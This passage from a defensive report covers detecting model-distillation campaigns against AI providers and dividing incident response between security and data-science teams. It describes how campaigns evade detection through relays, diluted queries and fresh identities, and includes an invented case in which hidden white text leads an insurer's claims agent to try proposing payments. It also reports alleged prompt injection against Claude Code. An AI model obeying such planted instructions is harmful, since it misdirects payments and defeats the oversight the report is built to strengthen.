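| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | A focus on agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision; later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
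| MiniMax | Over 13 million | A focus on coding and the use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The prompts suggested that someone was collecting training data, while the access data linked the accounts to one another and to a company. Anthropic also compared network addresses and in some cases received supporting evidence from other companies. Moonshot's activity was harder to recognise as a single operation because the company used several types of account and several routes to the model.

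Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch like this is useful evidence only alongside other links between the accounts.

Anthropic made a larger accusation to two US senators in June, alleging that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Each account would have averaged only about 26 exchanges a day.

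The September report accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation and gives figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges and period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | What the traffic contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak | A fixed prompt in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Requests from Moonshot's own customers |
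| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | No figure | Requests from DeepSeek customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | Claude's captured reasoning, sent back to Claude for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | Saved conversations between Xiaomi's models and their users |

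For most of these campaigns, Anthropic describes what the traffic contained but not which sign first exposed the campaign. It generally looks for metadata and irregular activity that connect accounts to proxy services, then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before acting. It also runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract the model's abilities. Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the cases show what evidence can expose a campaign but not how often Anthropic misses one.

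The fixed prompt in the Alibaba campaign would be a strong link between accounts. Khilar says this link exposed them, but Anthropic's report says only that each request contained the prompt. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 860, a volume that monitoring individual accounts might also detect.

The operators hid their access with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A sudden rise in traffic from one group of accounts just after a ban on another is therefore a useful lead. It does not prove that both groups serve the same customer, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

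A company can obtain a model's answers without opening an account in its own name. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. A buyer of old conversations never calls the model, so the provider's logs can show only the users and intermediaries the conversations came from.

Google has reported a smaller campaign, which *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) puts at 100,000 queries to Gemini, less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported in the same month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about such attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic believes US competition law makes this sharing harder.

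### The US advisory and the replies from China

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

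Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs in the advisory:

- use around the clock, without the pauses and variation of human users;
- an unusual ratio of subscription use to API use;
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use;
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts;
- sudden changes in identifying metadata.

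A provider can check most of these signs without reading a prompt. But legitimate software also runs around the clock, and a company that buys 50 subscriptions for a new team may quickly use them heavily. The agencies also recommend looking for malicious prompts and comparing information across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. A campaign that splits its requests evenly across ten services might look small on each one.

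The agencies also suggest that providers secretly change their answers to suspected operators, for example by limiting the reasoning they show or switching to a weaker model. This can make the copied answers less valuable, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier example, if the provider did this to every account with two independent alarms, five out of six affected customers would be harmless and would not know why their answers got worse. The agencies say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model this way.

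Chinese officials reject the accusations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying they have "no factual or legal basis". Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to Uren.

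In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

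Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence because it comes from private logs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that leading US developers face lawsuits over their training material, and that AI companies often distil models for legitimate purposes. The lawsuits do not affect whether the logs show coordinated accounts, but legitimate distillation makes detection harder because its prompts may look the same as those used in unauthorised distillation.

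### Finding a group from its questions alone

If attackers remove every link between accounts from the access data, the provider can only analyze their questions. Khilar, an independent researcher, tested what a provider can learn from these using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. He treated each disguised network address as an account. He developed his methods on about a million user messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, then tested them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks from May to September 2024.

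In each test, he replaced 50 harmless accounts with accounts that belonged to one simulated campaign. Together they sent about 1,640 questions a week, and each sent about as many as a typical user, so their volume revealed nothing. The most robust version of his method works as follows:

1. Turn each question into an embedding, and combine each account's embeddings into a fingerprint of its topics.
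2. Compare the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks. What remains is the account's deviation from normal use.
3. Compare the deviations of every pair of accounts, looking only at their direction.
4. Select the accounts that most strongly deviate in the same direction.
5. Score this group by how much it concentrates on a broad topic compared with how many near-copies it contains.
6. Raise an alarm if the score is higher than 99 percent of the scores from whole past weeks.

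The third step uses the cosine of the angle between two deviations a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

In a two-number example, accounts that deviate by (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 1 because they deviate in the same direction. An account that deviates by (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with both. Mixing ordinary questions into the first account might halve its deviation to (1.5, 2), but the cosines would stay the same.

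Khilar's original version also used the size of the deviation, so one person who asked only about chemistry homework could cause it to miss a campaign. A third version examines up to 20 groups and uses the highest score. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm during the 17 later weeks in the main test, with 64 to 252 accounts at a time.

| Traffic | Original version | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
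|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless weeks | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Simple campaign with questions from a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign with half its questions replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign that closely imitates real users' questions | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless test of a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless test of a model from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

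The three versions detected simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, while tests of individual accounts detected them in at most 1 percent of the development weeks. Detection also varied by subject. In the development weeks, the original version detected 93 percent of campaigns with generated mathematics questions and 62 percent with generated code questions, but only 1 percent of those with a broad mixture of instructions.

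When Khilar ran the direction-only version on all of each week's 260 to 469 accounts, it also detected the half-diluted campaigns in 96 percent of weeks. No version reliably detected the campaign that imitated real users.

Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would collect and tested it on school mathematics. This model lacked the skill at first, and campaigns that evaded every detector improved it at most 42 percent as much as a detectable campaign did. But another small model already had the skill and needed only 100 questions to learn the expected form of the answers, and ordinary-looking questions taught it just as well.

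### Harmless groups that look like a campaign

Ordinary users can also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar therefore argues that a campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group in the same week.

A simple formula describes the limit. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, independently of the other traffic. If a test detects the campaign with probability d, it also raises an alarm with probability d when the harmless group appears. Its false-alarm rate α is then at least πd, so

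d ≤ α / π.

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, no test of the questions can detect the campaign in more than 5 percent of weeks.

In the last two rows of the table, a customer who runs a standard mathematics test from several accounts to evaluate a model looks much like a company that is copying it. Khilar's method detects a coordinated change of topic, whatever its purpose. Access data can help tell them apart, for example if the accounts openly belong to one verified customer who has told the provider about the test. Even then, the provider may need to ask what the customer does with the answers.

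Comparing each week with whole past weeks kept false alarms closer to the intended 1 percent than fixed thresholds did, but Khilar still advises providers to expect about twice the intended rate. The correlation between harmless accounts roughly doubled between the two periods he studied, so one provider's results may not apply to another, or even to the same provider a year later.

Slow growth during the weeks used to set the thresholds remained the most serious weakness. In the later weeks, it cut the detection rate from 98 to 32 percent for the direction-only version and from 89 percent to zero for the version with up to 20 groups.

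The campaigns were also unusually easy to find because their accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05 percent. Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns when the attacker had 2.5 percent of accounts or less. The original version of the detector failed because it selected the wrong accounts. The attacker's accounts would still have scored above the threshold if it had selected them.

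### Expanding from accounts that are already linked

Access data can help with this selection problem. In another experiment, Khilar assumed that the provider had already linked 30 percent of a campaign's accounts by other means. He then searched for accounts whose questions deviated in the same direction and recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign. For a campaign of 50 accounts, that would mean starting with 15 and ending with 48 to 50.

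This is the best evidence for using one record to expand a lead from the other, but the conditions were favourable. Khilar used oracle thresholds, chosen using the same harmless weeks he was testing, whereas a provider has to choose its thresholds before it sees the traffic. He also gave the method the number of accounts in the campaign. If a provider assumed 100 accounts when there were 50, it would add at least 50 harmless ones to its list.

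A provider could also search in the other direction, using the payment methods, devices and network addresses of flagged accounts to find the rest of a campaign. In the development weeks, Khilar's original version flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts, but 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Analysts should review the resulting list before anyone blocks an account, since a group of harmless testers would produce an equally consistent list.

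A provider can also create new access evidence by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts take over its work. Because the times are random, changes in ordinary traffic cannot systematically produce the same effect. In Khilar's simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged harmless teams with backup accounts in 82 to 98 percent of runs. With one slowed period a week, the test takes twelve weeks, and it slows service for every harmless customer in the group.

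### Relayed requests from real users

An attacker with its own customers can forward their requests to another company's model, return the answers and keep copies for training, so it does not need to invent realistic questions. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests were spread over 5,380 accounts, so each account averaged about six a day, far too few to stand out by volume.

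Each forwarded question comes from someone who wants an answer, so tests for artificial or repetitive questions will detect little. If the forwarded questions match those of the provider's ordinary users in distribution and arrival pattern, Khilar's formula applies, and no test of the questions alone can reliably tell the two apart.

In practice, relayed traffic may not match so well. An account that forwards requests for many people might switch from Spanish tax law to a Python error and then to a wedding speech within a few minutes. A relay might also forward only the most valuable requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek selected users of particular coding tools, which would make its traffic less varied than that of a general chatbot. Khilar did not simulate relays and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment.

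Some requests may also reveal their source. The US agencies say MiniMax used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, believe it was a MiniMax product. A provider could search for such instructions, but a relay can remove them, and legitimate companies also give rented models their own product names.

The access data is therefore likely to contain the main evidence. A provider can look for accounts that share proxies, payment details or creation times, and for work that moves to other accounts after a ban. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, as Anthropic does when it finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

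Attackers can weaken this evidence too. According to the advisory, some resellers automatically obscure user metadata. A relay can also use a different network address and payment card for each account. If the relay reaches the model through a partner that retains no data, the provider may not have the prompts either. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus researchers' platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and soon continued development through subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users still reached Claude through partners that kept no data.

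## Dividing the work between data science and security teams

Combining access evidence with input evidence usually requires both the security and data science teams. Security staff know how attackers behave, what a stolen credential looks like in a log, how to preserve evidence and how to block an account without stopping the business. Data scientists know what the model normally receives, how it reacts to unusual inputs and how far to trust a statistical test.

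Suppose the insurer's software reports an MMD² of 0.07 for this week's letters, above the threshold of 0.02. A data scientist would see that the letters are unusually alike, but might not know that half of them came from a network a banned customer had used. A security analyst would recognise the network, but could not tell from the MMD² whether the letters contain an attack or just follow a new standard form.

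### How OWASP sorts the controls

In its guide to input threats, OWASP labels each control with a field of expertise. The last column gives examples of what each control needs from the other team.

| Control | OWASP's label | What the other team can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | Information security | Signs that the model is working badly |
| Rate limits | Information security | An estimate of how many queries an attack on this model needs |
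| Access control for the model | Information security | A list of the model's most sensitive functions |
| Detection of anomalous inputs | AI engineering | Known attacks to remove from the baseline |
| Detection of suspicious input series | AI engineering | Reliable account and session names |

The labels show who can build a control, but they don't specify who responds to its alarms. For both kinds of input test, OWASP refers readers to its monitoring advice on how to respond, so a test that a data scientist builds feeds into a process that the security team runs. The labels also overlap, because OWASP's control for input series includes counting one user's requests, as a rate limit does. Both teams might therefore build the same alarm, or each might leave it to the other.

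OWASP's *General controls* recommends including AI in the existing security programme instead of creating a separate one. It expects technical teams to depend on AI engineers for most AI-specific controls, because those controls need deep expertise. It also advises organisations to mix data scientists with software engineers instead of isolating AI engineering. That advice is mainly about writing maintainable software, but isolation causes problems for monitoring too.

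### Who does each task and who decides

The insurer could divide the work as follows, with one person deciding on each task even where several people do it.

| Task | Who does it | Who decides | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log design | Security engineers and application developers | Head of security | Data scientists, privacy officer |
| Baselines | Data scientists | Head of data science | Security analysts, who identify known attacks |
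| Thresholds | Data scientists | Manager of the security operations centre | Owner of the claims application |
| First review of an alarm | Security analyst on duty | The same analyst | Data scientist on call |
| Investigation | Security analyst for the accounts, data scientist for the inputs | Incident lead from the security team | Developers, privacy officer, model provider |
| Blocking | Security analyst | Incident lead | Owner of the claims application |
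| Rollback to an earlier model | Machine learning engineers | Incident lead during an attack, otherwise the model's owner | Data scientists, owner of the claims application |
| Retraining | Data scientists | The model's owner | Security analysts, who list suspect inputs |

Data scientists can calculate how many attacks and harmless letters each threshold would flag. The manager of the operations centre chooses the threshold because they have to find staff to check the alarms. Data scientists and the model's owner control retraining, but they need the security team to tell them which inputs an attacker may have sent.

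The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, divides roles in two responsibility matrices in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). One covers handling incidents, and the other covers maintaining playbooks, which are prepared plans for responding to particular attacks. The first three rows below come from the incident matrix and the last from the playbook matrix.

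| Activity | Who does it in CoSAI's matrix | Who decides | Comparison with the insurer's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI or machine learning engineer | Incident commander | Differs: a security analyst makes the first review |
| Technical investigation | AI or machine learning engineer | The same engineer, who consults the incident commander | Differs: both teams investigate, and a security specialist leads |
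| Take the model offline | AI or machine learning engineer | Incident commander | Agrees with the rule for a rollback during an attack |
| Set severity and priority in a playbook | Security operations centre | Product managers | Differs from the closest task, thresholds, where the centre's manager decides |

The incident matrix has no column for the security operations centre and the playbook matrix has none for data scientists, so neither shows how the two teams should share responsibility for the same alarm. The playbook matrix also makes nobody accountable for connecting playbooks to the software that automates responses, and assigns nobody to do the work of managing playbook versions. CoSAI presents the incident matrix as an example to adapt.

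Other sources do not assign the investigation to engineers. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) assigns threat detection and incident response to operations staff, including the security operations centre. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing machine learning from design to operation, makes one role responsible for both monitoring security and leading incident response.

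The type of attack probably matters more than job title in choosing who leads an investigation. An engineer is well suited to finding out why a model followed malicious instructions in a letter, but is a poor choice to lead the search for someone who has stolen an API key. When an alarm goes off, nobody may know which of these has happened, so the insurer does better to have a security analyst start every case and bring in a data scientist at a fixed point.

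### What studies of practice found

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though in some smaller organisations one person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that widely used machine learning software already resisted these attacks.

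Three years later, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reported interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers. None monitored their models for attacks, and only one had tested a model's vulnerability to them before release. Responsibility for defending models was usually undefined, and only one participant's company had a dedicated team for it. One data scientist in banking believed the security team would stop an attack before it reached the model, but called that team "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it.

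Together, the two studies describe people on data science and security teams who rely on protection that the other team does not provide. The samples limit how far this applies, because Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke mostly to organisations in security-sensitive fields and to no start-ups, and Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform.

The participants in the 2023 study paid some attention to their models' inputs. One occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier. Such a comparison might reveal an attack by accident, but only if someone considers an attack as a possible cause when the numbers change.

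Recent studies don't examine how teams divide the monitoring of deployed models, but they do cover related questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier interview study of machine learning practitioners. Almost two-thirds of them rated security as important or very important, yet 24 percent of them had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned.

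Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on machine learning was statistically associated with education or work experience in security, but not in machine learning. However, 12 people are too few to establish a difference between the two fields. For work experience, the p-value (the probability of so strong an association arising by chance) was 0.035 in security and 0.056 in machine learning, just on either side of the usual limit of 0.05.

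The most informative recent interviews are with security staff. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, as analysts, engineers, managers or testers who simulate attacks. The interviews were about using language models as tools in these centres, but several answers also apply to guarding models that other departments run.

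Many participants admitted that they did not understand what language models can do. One manager said that security operations centres lack the expertise to adapt a model to their own data. Another participant asked whether the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. A tester asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks".

The interviews also suggest that the two professions can mean different things by "model drift". Almost all participants connected it with new methods of attack, whereas a data scientist would also think of hailstorms and new customers. The definition that Thurner and colleagues showed them included the phrase "evolving security contexts", which may have influenced their answers. Even so, an alarm with only the message "drift detected" could lead an analyst to look for the wrong thing.

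### Separate teams, a placed data scientist or a joint team

| Arrangement | How an alarm moves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams with a handover | Security reviews it, then sends difficult cases to data science | Each team keeps its own managers and priorities | Cases wait between the teams |
| A data scientist placed in the security team | Both specialists look at it in the same room | Quick answers, and tests that suit the analysts' work | Dependence on one person, who may lose touch with the model's developers |
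| A joint team | One team builds the tests and answers the alarms | One manager is responsible for the whole chain | Expensive, and hard to justify for a few models |

Handing cases from the security team to data scientists can work during office hours if both teams agree on a time limit. If no data scientist is on call, a case handed over at 17:00 on Friday waits 64 hours, until 09:00 on Monday. A thief could use a stolen key throughout that time, so the security team needs authority to contain an attack before anyone has explained it.

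The best evidence for placing a technical specialist among analysts comes from a different task. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre. Two doctoral researchers joined as ordinary analysts, worked regular shifts and built an AI tool that gathers evidence and drafts reports on security alarms. Other experienced analysts could use the tool during the last four months.

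The analysts reused the tool's output in their closing reports in more than 90 percent of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of the time per case, compared with their own estimates for manual work. Banstola and colleagues say analysts adopted the tool largely because it presented evidence the way they would have, which made the evidence easy to check. After feedback from users, the team added screenshots of each lookup. A data scientist working apart from the analysts could easily have built a more accurate tool whose reports they didn't trust.

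The researchers evaluated their own tool at one centre, and the tool was built to process ordinary security alarms. The study therefore supports the placement of a data scientist only by analogy.

A joint team is harder to staff. Keeping one data scientist on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, even before holidays and illness. Some companies have no central machine learning team to draw on. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study in the semiconductor industry, describes one where specialists join projects as needed. At such a company, the person who understands a model may be working on another project when the model is attacked.

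The insurer can estimate its needs from the number of difficult cases. If five alarms a day each need a data scientist for 45 minutes, the work takes just under four hours a day, or about half of a full-time job. One person in the security team and a short on-call list would then make more sense than a joint team. A company that runs dozens of models, or sells access to one, may have enough cases to keep a joint team busy.

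### When the provider holds the logs

A small deployer may have no security team or data scientists, and may see only part of the evidence. According to CoSAI, providers should secure the model and the systems it runs on, and build in standard safeguards. Their customers should control prompts, filter inputs and outputs in their own applications, and detect incidents. A customer can therefore have to detect an attack whose traces are in the provider's logs.

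Some customers expect the provider to do all the security work. Ten of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed used another company's machine learning services, and one respondent said it expected its supplier to provide robust algorithms. OWASP allows providers and deployers to divide the work according to who can do it more easily, but says that any transfer of responsibility for rate limits or access control should be documented.

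*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks playbooks for AI incidents third in cost-effectiveness among its proposals. It suggests that deployers may need to disable an affected application, isolate compromised connections and coordinate with the provider. The provider may need to revoke API access, isolate an endpoint, pause further training or return to an earlier version of the model.

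Suppose a five-person insurance broker sends 300 requests a day to a rented model. It can do a good deal without access to the provider's logs:

1. Send every request through a small program of its own that records the user, time, key, input, output and the provider's request ID. At 6 kilobytes each, a year of records takes up less than 0.7 gigabytes.
2. Use a different key for each application, and limit spending where the provider allows it.
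3. Compare its own count with the provider's usage page every day. If the provider counts 340 requests and the broker recorded 300, someone may be using the key elsewhere.
4. Agree in advance on a security contact, a response time, the log fields the provider will release and the notice it will give before changing the model.
5. Practise revoking a key and working for a day without the model.

The daily comparison can reveal a stolen key even if the thief sends a modest number of ordinary questions. Retries or a fault in the broker's program could also explain the 40 extra requests, so the broker should check its error records before accusing anyone. The broker can't see the thief's address or questions unless the provider releases them.

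The security contact matters because CoSAI warns that ordinary support staff may not recognise a report of inconsistent outputs as a security incident. CoSAI recommends contacts who can tell prompt injection from drift, and separate response-time agreements for attacks and outages. The broker may have little power to negotiate, but it can compare providers on these points before choosing one.

Where a failure would have serious consequences, the response also includes working without the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, calls for manual fallback and coordination with vendors. For the broker, manual fallback might simply mean that people read the letters. The review also recommends that incident plans cover prompts, outputs, tool permissions and the authority to make decisions, as well as the model.

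### What an alarm has to contain

The other team should be able to act on an alarm without asking its sender what it means. OWASP suggests including a unique ID, the time, the type of threat, the source, the severity, the request and response, a description of the behaviour, and possible next steps. The insurer adds a comparison with the baseline, the software versions, likely harmless causes, and the name of an owner.

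In this invented alarm, the insurer's agent now processes customers' letters as soon as they upload them.

| Part of the alarm | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and time | A-1147, 24 November 2026, 10:12 UTC |
| Suspected attack | Search for a prompt injection that works; medium confidence |
| Severity | High, because the agent can propose payments |
| Source | Customer account c-4471, a repair garage; network not seen before |
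| Behaviour | 38 very similar letters in 52 minutes; this customer normally sends four a day |
| Comparison with the baseline | Average similarity to the nearest earlier letter is 0.97; 99.9 percent of harmless letters score below 0.90 |
| Evidence | Links to all 38 request records, with inputs, outputs, filter scores and tool calls |
| Versions | Model build 2026-10-30; fixed instructions v18; detector v6 |
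| Possible harmless causes | A standard form; a scanner that sends duplicates |
| Next step | Hold payment proposals, then read three letters |
| Owner | Analyst on duty; data scientist on call if the letters contain instructions |

The security analyst can act on the account and network, and the data scientist can reproduce the score from the requests and versions. The alarm also shows how rare a similarity of 0.97 is among harmless letters, because the number means little to someone who does not know the test.

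### One alarm from first review to a new threshold

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Monitoring software | Raises the alarm and assigns it to the analyst on duty |
| 10:20 | Security analyst | Asks the finance department to hold six payment proposals worth €27,300; reads three letters and finds white text addressed to the model |
| 10:35 | Security analyst | Copies the evidence and suspends its scheduled deletion |
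| 10:50 | Security analyst | Limits the account to one letter an hour and switches off the payment tool for its letters |
| 11:30 | Data scientist | Begins the diagnosis |
| 13:10 | Security analyst | Phones the garage, whose staff did not send the letters; finds a second account on the same network |
| 14:30 | Incident lead | Blocks the second account, orders a new password for the garage and decides against a rollback |
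| 15:30 | Both specialists | Agree on the findings and close the case |
| Next morning | Operations centre's manager | Approves a trial of a new threshold |

Holding the payments comes first because it prevents the most serious harm without changing any evidence. The analyst then copies the evidence before limiting the account, as CoSAI recommends, because some containment measures, such as clearing a conversation or resetting an agent's memory, destroy information that investigators need. However, CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection includes steps to isolate the user's session, alert the security operations centre and record the incident, but no separate step for copying evidence first.

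The analyst saves the original files, since a printout would lose the white text. The analyst also saves the fixed instructions, the model's settings and its exact outputs, because the model may answer differently next time. At the attacker's pace, the 15 minutes of copying allow about 11 more letters. The insurer can accept this while the payments are on hold. If it could not stop the payments, the analyst should limit the account immediately and copy whatever remains.

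The analyst may limit a single account without permission but needs the incident lead's approval to block one. This allows a quick response while protecting a customer who may be a victim. The gateway and the payment system enforce the limit. OWASP advises that containment should not depend on the agent's cooperation, since a compromised agent might ignore an instruction to stop.

The data scientist then works through five checks:

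1. She sorts the letters by time. The injection filter blocked 11 of them and passed 27. Its scores fall from 0.93 for the earliest letters to 0.31 for the latest, which suggests that someone is rewording the hidden instruction until it passes.
2. She scores 1,000 stored harmless letters again. The results match the old ones, so a change in the detector did not cause the alarm.
3. She runs one hostile letter 20 times with the payment tool disconnected. The agent tries to propose a payment nine times. A single run could easily have made the letter look harmless.
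4. She searches other customers' uploads for similar hidden text and finds four letters from the second account.
5. She looks for the way the attacker learned which letters had passed. The customer website announced immediately when a letter needed a manual check.

She also tests the previous model build, which tries to propose a payment in eight of 20 runs. A rollback would therefore disrupt the claims department without solving the problem.

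Before closing the case, the two specialists check every payment proposal since the intruder's first login. CoSAI recommends finding out which decisions a compromised model influenced, and checking that its behaviour has returned to normal. In their report, the specialists separate facts from inferences, as OWASP advises. For example, they list it as a fact that both accounts used the same network, and as an inference that one person controlled them. The legal department decides whether the insurer has to report the incident to an authority or to customers.

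A fixed checklist helps different analysts handle such a case in the same way. In several studies reviewed by Ndichu and colleagues, an explicit structure for investigations made analysts more consistent and improved their results.

The threshold can wait until the next day, when nobody is under pressure. The agent processes 2,000 letters a day with the payment tool switched on, and the analysts have time for 20 more alarms a day. The data scientist calculates what different thresholds would have done:

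| Filter threshold | Hostile letters caught, of the 27 missed | Harmless letters flagged | False alarms a day from 2,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (current) | 0 | 0.2% | 4 |
| 0.60 | 19 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.50 | 26 | 2% | 40 |

A threshold of 0.60 adds 16 alarms a day, which the team can manage, while 0.50 adds 36. The manager therefore approves a one-week trial of 0.60 for letters that the agent processes with the payment tool on. Applying the same threshold to all 100,000 daily requests would add about 800 false alarms a day if harmless requests scored similarly.

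The 27 letters are variations of one person's attack, so catching 19 of them does not mean the filter would catch 70 percent of other attacks. The insurer also delays the website's message about manual checks, which slows the attacker's search without adding alarms. CoSAI recommends that both teams review an incident together within one to two weeks of resolving it, by which time the trial results are available.

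### Unowned alarms and other common failures

An alarm may sit untouched because each team thinks the other is responsible for it. Mink and colleagues found undefined responsibilities, which make this likely, especially for input tests that data scientists build and then connect to the security team's queue. Every detector needs a named owner before it goes live, and every alarm needs a time limit after which it goes to someone else. The insurer can also count the alarms that expire unopened each week.

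A model release can overwhelm the queue even when there is no attack. Suppose an alarm fires when the agent makes more than 15 calls on one letter, and a new version normally makes 20 calls where the old one made 12. All 2,000 letters a day then trigger the alarm. The data science team can prevent this by testing the new version on stored letters with the detectors running, and by telling the security team about the release. It can then release the new version for 1 percent of letters first, which would cause at most 20 of these alarms a day. If a flood occurs anyway, analysts can use the version field to group the alarms into one case. They should not switch off the detector, because an attacker might be active on the same day.

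Suspect inputs can also enter training data. Suppose the insurer retrains its injection filter every month and labels all letters that raised no alarm as harmless. The filter would then be trained to let through letters like the 27 hostile ones it missed. CoSAI considers it essential to track which user inputs enter training data and how they affect it. The insurer can keep new letters out of training for 30 days and mark suspect ones by document ID, so that investigators can still remove them later. It should mark suspect letters in its baselines the same way.

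Privacy rules can cause a different problem if they let data scientists read prompts but bar the analysts who have to judge the alarms. An analyst who sees only a similarity score of 0.97 may close the case because most earlier alarms were false. Redacted text is often enough for the first review. When it isn't, the analyst needs to be able to open the full text of the flagged letters, and only those, within minutes and without waiting for a manager. The system can record the reason for each access for the privacy officer to review afterwards.
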